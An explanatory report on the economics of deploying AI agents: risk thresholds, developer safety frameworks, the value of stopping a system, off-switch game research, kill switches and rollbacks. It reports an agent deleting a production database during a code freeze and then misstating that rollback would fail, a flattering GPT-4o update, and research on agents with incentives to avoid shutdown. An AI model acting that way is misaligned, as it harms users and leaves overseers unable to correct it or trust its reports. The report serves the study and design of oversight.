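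A very large organisation with many separate risks can rely more on average outcomes, because one disaster will not ruin it and gains elsewhere will help cover the loss. This works only if the risks are independent. If thousands of companies run agents on the same model and an update introduces a fault, many of those agents may fail in the same week, and even an insurer with thousands of customers could struggle to pay the claims.

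### Harms without a price, and the cost of delay

Critics also object that cost-benefit analysis has to put a price on things that have none, such as a life or a person's privacy. Regulators disagree on how much of such harm is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

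An organisation that deploys a dangerous system has judged the danger acceptable, whether or not it put a price on it. It can report expected deaths, privacy breaches and money separately instead of converting everything into dollars, set a firm limit on the first two, and compare costs only among the options within those limits. Benefits can be just as hard to price. Maritime regulators used airline revenue to work out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death, but Koessler and colleagues point out that company revenue may not reflect many of AI's benefits to society, such as scientific advances.

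People who favour fast deployment raise a different objection, that caution also harms people. They are right, and the analysis should count this harm against waiting. Suppose a hospital system would save 30 lives a year but cause 10 deaths through its mistakes, and six months of testing would reduce those deaths to 4 a year. The delay loses 15 lives that the system would have saved and avoids 5 deaths that it would have caused, a net loss of 10 lives. The safer system then causes 6 fewer deaths a year, so it makes up for that loss after 20 months of use. If the hospital expects to replace the system within a year, it should not wait. The argument for speed therefore has to count the lives a delay would save as well as the lives it would lose.

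### Marginal risk

AI developers often assess a new model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what is already available. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, the new model adds little danger, even though people will misuse it. The supermarket group similarly compared its agent with its clerks, who also make mistakes.

This is sensible as long as people state the difference in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, so a model that increased that cost by 1% would do about $5 billion of damage a year. The estimate has a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the damage could be as low as $1 billion or as high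 as $10 billion.

Measuring marginal risk understates the total harm when every developer does it. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that, on its own, would add $10 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Criminals need only one such model, so the second would add only $1 billion. If each company expects the other to go ahead, each can truthfully describe its own marginal risk as $1 billion. Both release their models, and the annual harm rises by $11 billion, but their two assessments add up to only $2 billion. Koessler and colleagues warn of this problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

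The baseline can also rise over time. Once a dangerous model is on the market, the next developer can include it in the baseline for its own model. A company can avoid this by comparing its models with the tools available at a fixed date. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice who already had unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

### How developers combine fixed limits with cost-benefit reasoning

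Older industries combine fixed limits with cost-benefit analysis. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable whatever the benefit, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators have to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

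Koessler and colleagues want AI governance to move in this direction. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, the point at which a model can do something dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. They recommend that developers act mainly on capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test, and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds. They think that until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They would also prefer regulators to set the thresholds, because a company has a weak incentive to limit harm to other people.

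Developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that their safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has a structure close to the nuclear industry's, with "yellow lines" that call for stronger precautions and "red lines" that require developers to suspend work, but these lines are also mostly based on model capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's framework, which committed the company to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable one of the framework's disaster scenarios if Meta could not reduce the risk. Below that level, Meta would consider both risks and benefits.

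Anthropic has moved further towards cost-benefit reasoning. It used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now publishes regular reports explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

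Anthropic has some protection against the trap of marginal risk. It must acknowledge in its reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the benefits are large enough, and the policy gives no figure for how much risk they could justify.

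OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the company's thresholds fixed but allows it to relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. OpenAI must first find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The second condition offers limited protection, because if several developers adopted the same rule, each could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer while the general standard fell.

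OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, covers smaller disasters, including any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This is far below the older framework's bar for severe harm. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. The framework still does not define an acceptable level of risk as a probability.

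Anterola and colleagues tried to work out numerical limits that could apply to every developer, and found that companies' thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model would cause, so the same model could cross the first and not the second. Anterola and colleagues' calculation also depends on how a developer releases a model. They set exposure at 1 for a public API and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model and remove its protections. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, using their own assumptions for many of the inputs, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a number.

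OpenAI had to apply its top threshold for the first time in 2026. The framework required it to halt further development of a model with "Critical" cybersecurity abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI thought Astra might qualify, and it kept many of the model's training and testing jobs on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The threshold made the release slower and more expensive, but it did not determine whether the remaining risk was worth taking. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation on that, and the chief executive or their appointee decides.

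## What the ability to stop is worth

In its estimates for the payments agent, the supermarket group assumed that nobody would stop the agent once a fault began. In practice, staff would be watching and could switch it off. Economists can value that ability using a method they first developed for decisions about wild land.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines decisions to develop land when nobody yet knows what the untouched land is worth. Claude Henry studied the same problem separately that year. An owner who keeps a forest this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it can't be undone. If better information will arrive later, keeping the forest is worth more than its average value, because the owner can still act on that information. Economists call this extra worth option value, or quasi-option value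 to distinguish it from another idea with the same name.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Suppose the farmland would be worth $120 million. The forest is worth $200 million if its plants turn out to hold valuable genetic information and $20 million if they don't, with even chances, so its average value is $110 million. An owner who had to decide today would clear it. But suppose research will settle the question within a year, and waiting costs $5 million in lost crops. The owner can wait, keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise:

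(50% × $200m) + (50% × $115m) = **$157.5m**

Waiting is worth $37.5 million more than clearing the forest now. This gain depends on the owner learning something in time to use it. If the research would never reach an answer, the owner would gain nothing by waiting.

Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value is never negative, even for someone who cares only about average results, so the gain does not depend on a dislike of risk. Option value may still be small. The OECD found few attempts to measure it, and one of them, on Costa Rican forests, concluded that it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. A company should likewise get its estimates of losses roughly right before it refines its estimate of what its off switch is worth.

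A company can keep its options open by waiting, as the forest owner does, or by deploying a system it can switch off. Deploying earns money in the meantime and may expose faults that tests would miss. But it keeps the company's options open only to the extent that the company can undo what the system has done.

### A perfectly informed stop

The most a stop could be worth is easy to calculate. Let U be the value of letting the system act, and count stopping it as zero. Someone who has to decide without knowing U looks at its average, written E[U], and goes ahead only if that is positive. This is worth max(E[U], 0), the larger of the average and zero. Someone who knows U in advance goes ahead whenever U is positive and stops the system whenever it is negative, which is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The difference is the value of a perfectly informed stop:

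**Value of the stop = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

This has the same form as Fisher's expression for option value. Full deployment would lose the supermarket group an average of $0.3 million a year, so without a stop the group would decline to deploy and earn nothing. With a perfect stop, it would earn $5 million in the 90% of years without a serious fault and lose nothing in the rest, for an average of $4.5 million a year. The group should therefore pay at most $4.5 million a year for any stop.

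### The off-switch game

The same formula appears in a model of whether an AI agent would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses the worry that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know exactly what value, U, the action has to a human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

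The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human. A rational human who knows U, the action's value to them, will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0). The difference is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, and it equals the value of a perfectly informed stop. This incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

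Human error can reverse this result. Suppose an action is equally likely to gain the human $3 million or lose $1 million, so acting at once is worth $1 million on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth $1.5 million. If the human chooses wrongly more than a quarter of the time, waiting is worth less than $1 million, so the robot does better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A robot that is certain it knows U will wait only for a human who never errs.

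Designers could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it less certain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Later researchers have questioned most of the game's assumptions. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a robot whose model of human values contains a mistake. If a programming error makes the robot count some harms as benefits, it may ignore an order to stop. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain of learning what people really prefer. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* looks at the assumption that the game lasts only one round. With more rounds, a robot that is switched off loses the chance to learn and act in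 later ones, which gives it a reason to stay on.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The assistant knows whether its code was written for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the human knows which version is installed. Old code on the new system fails to delete the files, while new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks first, the pair score 1 point on average. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the human's aims, working with a perfectly rational human, sometimes does best by not asking. Garber and colleagues also find cases in which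 giving the human more information makes the assistant ask less often.

The game's main lesson has held up better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when human reasoning is limited, an AI system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want. But the result describes an ideal agent, and nobody built today's language-model agents to calculate this way. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Carey's argument, favours systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified component working correctly. The supermarket group can go further by keeping the switch outside the agent, at the bank, where it works regardless of what the agent has inferred about its owners' wishes.

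### A stop that sometimes fails

A real stop is worth less than a perfect one. Staff notice a fault only after it has done some damage, and the mechanism may fail when they use it. Suppose the group installs a stop that works nine times in ten. When it works, it cuts the loss from a minor fault from $10 million to $1 million, and from a severe fault from $200 million to $20 million. The average loss from each fault becomes:

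- **Minor fault:** (90% × $1m) + (10% × $10m) = $1.9m
- **Severe fault:** (90% × $20m) + (10% × $200m) = $38m

Full deployment, which lost $0.3 million a year on average without a stop, now makes money:

(90% × $5m) − (8% × $1.9m) − (2% × $38m) = **+$3.59m**

The ability to stop the agent also costs money. Suppose the group spends $0.4 million a year on upkeep, and staff stop the agent six times a year for problems that turn out not to exist. Each false stop costs $50,000 in late payments and staff time, so the six cost $0.3 million. After these costs, the expected result is $2.89 million.

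How much the group gains from the stop depends on what it would have done otherwise. If it would not have deployed at all, it gains $2.89 million. If it would have chosen the narrow deployment, worth $1.1 million, it gains about $1.8 million by switching to full deployment with a stop. If it would have deployed fully without a stop, at an average loss of $0.3 million, it gains $3.19 million. A company determined to deploy therefore gains more from a stop than a cautious one.

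The stop is worth having even if it is not very reliable. If it worked only half the time, full deployment would still be worth $1.16 million a year. But its average reliability can hide a weakness in severe faults, where it matters most, because a fault that corrupts the billing system might also disable the stop. If the stop worked nine times in ten for minor faults but only half the time for severe ones, the expected result would fall from $2.89 million to $1.45 million.

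The stop also doesn't remove the risk of ruin. The group still has a 0.2% chance each year of a severe fault that the stop fails to contain. If it has only $60 million to cover a $200 million loss, its loss limit still rules out full deployment. It could add the stop to the narrow deployment instead. If a working stop cut that option's severe loss from $40 million to $4 million, the expected result would rise from $1.1 million to about $1.7 million after costs, and the group could afford the $40 million loss if the stop failed.

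These figures include the suppliers' losses. If the group counted only its own money, full deployment would be worth $3.7 million without the stop and $3.65 million with it. A finance department that looked only at the group's accounts would therefore cancel the stop, even though it would save suppliers an average of $3.24 million a year.

### Why speed matters, and where

The example assumed that a working stop would cut losses by nine-tenths. How much a stop really saves depends largely on the exposure time, the time from the start of the misbehaviour until someone ends it:

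**Loss = harm per minute × (detection time + decision time + execution time) + harm that continues after the stop**

Detection time is how long a person or monitoring system takes to notice the problem. Decision time is how long people take to agree on a stop, and execution time is how long the stop takes to work. The table applies the formula to three invented faults in the payments agent. The first matches the minor fault and the last matches the severe fault, in the cases where the stop works.

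| Fault | Harm per minute | Detection | Decision | Execution | Harm after the stop | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payments | $10,000 | 10 minutes | 85 minutes | 5 minutes | None | $1.0m |
| Small overpayments | $20 | 60 days | 1 day | 5 minutes | None | $1.76m |
| Corrupted billing records | $100,000 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | $18m | $20m |

Most of the loss from the duplicate payments builds up while people decide what to do. An alarm rings after ten minutes, but staff then spend almost an hour and a half finding a manager willing to halt all payments. If the group let the alarm stop the agent automatically, the exposure time would fall to 15 minutes and the loss to $150,000. In fast failures like this one, decision time often makes up most of the exposure time if monitoring detects the failure quickly.

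The overpayments do much less harm per minute but cost more in total, because nobody notices them for two months. Buying an instant kill switch would save the group $100. Checking a sample of payments every week could cut detection time to seven days and the loss to about $230,000, if the sample was large enough to reveal the problem.

A faster stop would not help much with the billing records either. Halving the exposure time would save only $1 million of the $20 million, because suppliers cannot collect their money until someone repairs the records. Good backups would do more to reduce this loss.

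The formula uses a constant rate of harm per minute, so it underestimates the loss from errors that spread. If the rate of harm doubles every ten minutes, about half the total comes in the last ten minutes. Cutting ten minutes from any of the delays would then roughly halve the loss, so the group should cut whichever delay is cheapest to shorten.

### How sure to be before stopping

Staff who see an alarm usually don't know whether the fault is real. Let p be the probability that it is, C the cost of a false stop, and L the loss that a stop would still prevent. If staff let the agent run, they can expect to lose p × L. If they stop it, they can expect to waste (1 − p) × C. Stopping is better when:

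p × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the stopping threshold, the probability above which they should stop:

**p\* = C / (C + L)**

For a minor fault in the payments agent, a false stop costs $50,000, while stopping for a real fault cuts the loss from $10 million to $1 million, saving $9 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability that an alarm is real exceeds $50,000 / $9,050,000, or about 0.55%, so staff should stop the agent even if 179 out of 180 such alarms are false. With six false alarms a year and a real fault about once in ten years, roughly one alarm in 61 is real, or 1.6%, so stopping for every alarm makes sense on these figures.

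People may find such a low threshold hard to accept, because nearly every stop will look like a mistake. A manager who stops the agent six times a year for nothing must explain six visible mistakes, and may go ten years without visibly preventing a loss.

L is the loss that a stop can still prevent, which is usually less than the total loss from the fault. Once the agent has done most of its damage, a stop may save little. If only $50,000 of avoidable loss remains, the threshold rises to 50%. L should also include losses to other people. If the group ignored its suppliers' losses, it would set L close to zero for a fault in the billing system and hardly ever stop the agent.

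The rule assumes that staff must either stop the agent now or let it run, but they may be able to check first. Suppose a five-minute check would settle whether an alarm about duplicate payments is real. If the chance that it is real is 1.6%, letting the agent run for five more minutes at $10,000 a minute would cost about $800 on average, and the check would nearly always save the $50,000 cost of a false stop. The group should check first, but it should set a time limit, because an inconclusive check can easily stretch to the 85 minutes of decision time in the table.

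Stopping a system can itself cause harm, so L must be the loss prevented minus that harm. If cutting the power to a driverless lorry on a motorway would cause a worse crash than the fault would, L is negative and no level of certainty justifies that kind of stop. False stops can also cost far more than they do for invoices. If patients depended on a hospital system and a false stop did $20 million of harm, the threshold for preventing a $9 million loss would be 69%. An organisation in this position needs a safer way to stop the system before it can justify stopping on weak evidence.

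Each false stop also makes people a little less likely to respond to the next alarm. The supermarket group could in theory put up with 63 false stops a year, more than one a week, before it would do better not to deploy, but its staff would probably lose faith in the alarm long before then. If they came to ignore half of the real alarms, the chance of a successful stop would fall from 90% to 45%, which would cost the group and its suppliers $1.9 million a year. The rule doesn't account for this because it treats each alarm separately. A false stop therefore costs more than $50,000, and the group may save more by improving its alarms than by adjusting the threshold.

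### What economists say about learning by deploying

Option value depends on learning more later, and economists disagree about where information on AI's harms will come from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume it arrives over time, regardless of how many people use the technology. In their model of a whole economy, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely.

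Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology only when:

**Immediate gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it**

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back. At any given moment, halving η strengthens the case for adoption as much as halving μ. An economy that could reliably abandon a technology that proved harmful could therefore adopt it sooner.

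Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage in the affected sectors is one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage. They also find that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the harm, much as the supermarket group did when it left out its suppliers.

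They advise caution about these conclusions, which depend on the model's assumptions. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In Gans's model, people discover harm by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to discover it in time. Suppose AI brings a benefit of $1 million a year but has a 30% chance of also doing $4 million of damage a year. In the first year, society loses $0.2 million on average. Under full adoption, people know by the end of that year whether AI is harmful. If they can withdraw it, the second year is worth $0.7 million on average, because they continue only in the 70% of cases where it is safe. Without discounting the second year, adopting AI is worth $0.5 million on average over both years, even though adopting it for only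 one year would not be worthwhile.

Deploying AI to learn about its harms is an attractive gamble because adopters can withdraw. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimist should slow down, although a moderate pessimist may still want to adopt a little to learn. If laboratory tests could reveal the same harms, nobody would need to deploy AI just to learn about them.

Gans's assumption seems more realistic for failures that appear only in live use, such as two companies' agents reacting badly to each other. But in his model, full adoption reveals any harm within a single period, and rare faults take longer to appear. The supermarket group would soon learn how often its agent misreads an invoice, but even ten years without a severe fault would barely change its 2% estimate, and the group would be exposed to that fault throughout. Gans's argument therefore supports deploying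 quickly where failures are common and reversible, but is much weaker for giving the agent access to the billing system.

*The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, recommends running more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, and looking for ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

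## Ways to restrict, shut down and roll back a system

How reversible an AI deployment is depends largely on which controls its operators set up beforehand. Many of these controls leave most of the system running, and some undo changes instead of stopping anything, though people often call any of them a kill switch.

Suppose the supermarket group's payments agent starts paying some invoices twice. Staff can restrict the agent by capping its payments at $1,000 each, or pause it by suspending its work but keeping its queue, so it can resume from the same point. Shutting it down ends the whole agent. Rolling it back returns the model, its settings or the data it changed to an earlier state, such as last week's instructions. Repairing it means finding and removing the cause, perhaps a fault in how the program matches invoices to orders.

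A shutdown ends the duplicate payments but leaves the suppliers' accounts wrong. A rollback may restore a version that worked, even before anyone knows what went wrong with the new one. The group can't safely use the new version again until it is repaired, which can take weeks, so people usually restrict or stop a system first.

### From five categories to many levels

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues drew up an early list of controls for developers that offer a model through an API. They sorted them into five categories:

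1. User-based restrictions, such as blocking certain customers or serving only approved ones.
2. Access frequency limits, such as a cap on the number of prompts per hour.
3. Capability or feature restrictions, such as filtering out dangerous answers or reducing how much text the model can process at once.
4. Use case restrictions, such as banning high-stakes applications or limiting the tools a model can use.
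5. Shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting its power or destroying it.

A developer can combine these measures, for example by letting outside auditors retrain a model for special tasks while giving other customers only a narrower version. In the hypothetical case where a higher hourly limit let agents destabilise a small country, the developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

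The list is outdated in that it assigns nearly every control to the developer and omits the option of a deployer revoking an agent's credentials, probably because few agents had credentials in 2023.

In their more current November 2026 guide for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise and colleagues sort controls by the level of the technology they act on. Each level has precise and blunt controls. At the network level, a precise control temporarily blocks a single address, while a blunt one cuts the connections between many. At the infrastructure level, a control can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

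The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its developer may only need to restrict access to the API or block the criminal's internet address. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, several owners may have to use broader controls together.

The 2023 categories are still useful to a developer deciding what to limit. CSET's levels are more useful in an emergency that involves several companies, because someone has to contact the owner of each level.

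### Seven controls, from narrow to broad

The speeds in this table are rough estimates of execution time alone.

| Control | Who holds it | How fast it acts | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user | Developer, or deployer for its own users | Seconds to minutes | Little, unless many people share the account |
| Limit rate or spending | Developer or deployer | Immediately, if set beforehand | Legitimate heavy use |
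| Disable a function | Usually the deployer | Seconds with a prepared switch, hours or days if it needs new code | Everyone who uses the function |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | Deployer, or the bank or host that issued them | Seconds to minutes | Other programs that share the credentials |
| End a session | Deployer | Seconds | Work in progress |
| Withdraw a model version | Developer or cloud platform | Minutes to about a day | Every application built on that version |
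| Disconnect machines | Cloud host or data centre operator | Minutes if the owner agrees, much longer if a court must order it | Everything else on those machines |

A developer can only block a user it can identify. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who reach a model through another company's application are harder to identify than paying customers. If one person misuses a travel app's chatbot, the model's developer may have to choose between blocking the whole app and blocking nobody.

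An allowlist instead keeps approved customers connected when everyone else loses access. Attackers might still get in by breaking into those customers' accounts, as O'Brien and colleagues illustrate with a second hypothetical case. Someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and users of the leaked model find ways to trick a different company's model into revealing dangerous information, including how to make airborne rabies. The second company considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides to cut them off too because of the risk to their accounts.

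Limits on speed and spending can work before anyone notices a problem. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, repeats an account of four research agents that ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages back and forth thousands of times a day. Every automatic check showed the system as healthy, and nobody noticed the loop until someone opened a $47,000 invoice. The story is second-hand, but it shows how a limit would help. At a steady rate, the agents were spending about $4,300 a day, so a ceiling of $500 a day would have halted them in under three hours. A spending limit offers much less protection against an agent that can cause a disaster with one inexpensive action.

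Hemingway also tests a stop flag, a setting that the program around the agent checks before every step and that the agent cannot change. Each step of the test agent takes a fifth of a second, so it stops almost at once. A real agent with such a flag would finish its current step before stopping, even if that step was a large bank transfer.

Deployers can often disable a function faster than developers can remove an ability from a model. The supermarket group could take away the agent's tool for editing billing records in seconds. A developer that wanted its model to stop helping people design viruses might have to retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues note that one common method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability to produce them.

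Revoking credentials works best when each agent has its own. If the payments agent shared a bank login with the payroll program, staff would hesitate to cancel that login the day before payday. Staff also need a full list of the agent's credentials, because they cannot revoke one they don't know about. Salesforce's MuleSoft has built Agent Kill Switch, which, according to Axios, targets the resources agents need.

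Ending a session helps when the cause lies in that session, such as a malicious email the agent has just read, but a fault in the model or its instructions will probably recur in the next session. TechTarget distinguishes a hard stop, which cuts the agent's connections, ends its running programs and revokes its keys, from a quarantine, which suspends one problematic task or queue without crashing the rest. A quarantine disrupts less work in progress, and staff can lift it if the alarm was false.

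Withdrawing a model version affects everyone who relies on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers have built on, since a withdrawal can break those customers' applications, send them to a competitor and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only after a government directive.

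Disconnecting machines is the bluntest control. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the responses to an out-of-control system as a six-step ladder:

1. The developer and deployer monitor the system.
2. The developer or cloud provider revokes its credentials or disconnects it from the network.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
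5. The authorities compel network companies to cut the building off.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts its electricity.

Colgan and colleagues put cutting electricity last because it is the most costly and least precise response. It may also have little effect, since backup generators and batteries can keep a data centre running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. They conclude that American officials could not legally cut the power to an escaped system fast enough. The group could unplug its own server at any time, but this would also stop any other programs running on it.

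### Preparing a rollback

An organisation can only return a system to an earlier state if it has kept that state. For a model, this means using a fixed version, whose name or date always refers to the same weights, instead of the developer's latest version. The deployer should also record the agent's instructions, tools and settings, because these can cause faults too. Changes to these caused the six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, and going back to older weights would not have fixed the problems.

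Rolling back also requires an earlier version that is available and free of the fault. Developers retire old models, so a deployer that rents access to a model may have no earlier version to return to. If developers cannot tell whether previous versions have the same fault, O'Brien and colleagues advise them to consider withdrawing one or more of those versions too.

A feature flag is a switch, separate from the program's code, that turns a function on or off. Without one, engineers who want to turn off a new function have to reinstall the old code, perhaps on hundreds of machines. Unleash, which sells software for managing feature flags, recommends using them so that installing new code doesn't immediately expose people to it. The group could install a new version of the payments agent on Monday, leave it switched off, turn it on for a few suppliers on Tuesday and turn it off again in seconds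 if something went wrong.

A staged release gives a change to a small share of users first. Unleash suggests starting with 1% of traffic. This limits the damage from a bad change, but a small trial can miss rare faults. The group's agent handles a million invoices a year, so 1% is about 27 a day. If a new version misdirected one payment in 100, the trial would produce a mistake about every four days. If it misdirected one in 10,000, the trial would produce an average of one mistake a year, with a 37% chance of none in that time. Extending the trial to 10% of invoices would cut the average wait for a mistake to about five weeks.

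A small trial also doesn't limit every kind of damage. An agent that handles only 1% of invoices but can edit the whole billing system could still corrupt all of it.

Data needs separate preparation. A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment, and a backup is a copy kept for recovery, ideally somewhere else. If the group takes a snapshot every hour, it can lose up to an hour of work when it restores one. Faults that nobody notices quickly are harder to undo. If the agent has been making small errors in billing records for 60 days, the group needs a copy more than 60 days old, and restoring it would also erase two months of correct changes. A log of each change the agent made would let staff reverse the bad ones and keep the rest.

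Rolling back a model doesn't undo the changes it has already made to data. If an agent has sent $1 million in duplicate payments, going back to last week's version prevents more of them, but the $1 million is still in the suppliers' accounts. The group running the agent has to undo its effects separately, which isn't always possible.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

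OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see from users' reactions and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old model back first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday 29 April that paying users would have it later that day.

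Detection took about three days from the start of the release and the rollback took another day, so better testing would have saved more time than a faster rollback. The change to the system prompt was valuable because it gave users some protection during the slower rollback.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also released the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and those who tried the new model seemed to like it. People often enjoy flattery, and the test counted signs of approval such as thumbs-up ratings, so the fault looked like an improvement. OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the update, which it thinks helped cause the problem.

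Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions, and later said this was the wrong call. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the tests look good, to test specifically for flattery, and to consider letting volunteers try some updates early.

The rollback returned ChatGPT's users to the old model but could not undo the effects of bad advice they had already acted on over the weekend. It also removed any improvements in the update, which OpenAI had designed partly to make better use of memory and more recent information.

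### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his production database, which held the application's live data.

The agent then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway, and LatestLY quotes his post, in which he said it had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known which recovery options it had. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data. An organisation should test its rollback in advance, and should not rely on the agent that caused the damage to say whether it works.

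Replit's rollback reverses everything after the chosen point, including the user's edits, database changes and the agent's record of the conversation, according to a description quoted by The Stack. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced improvements to the rollback system. He also announced two restrictions that may matter more: automatic separation of test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A few days later, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of someone who was trying it out, in a case described by the engineer Jack Vanlightly.

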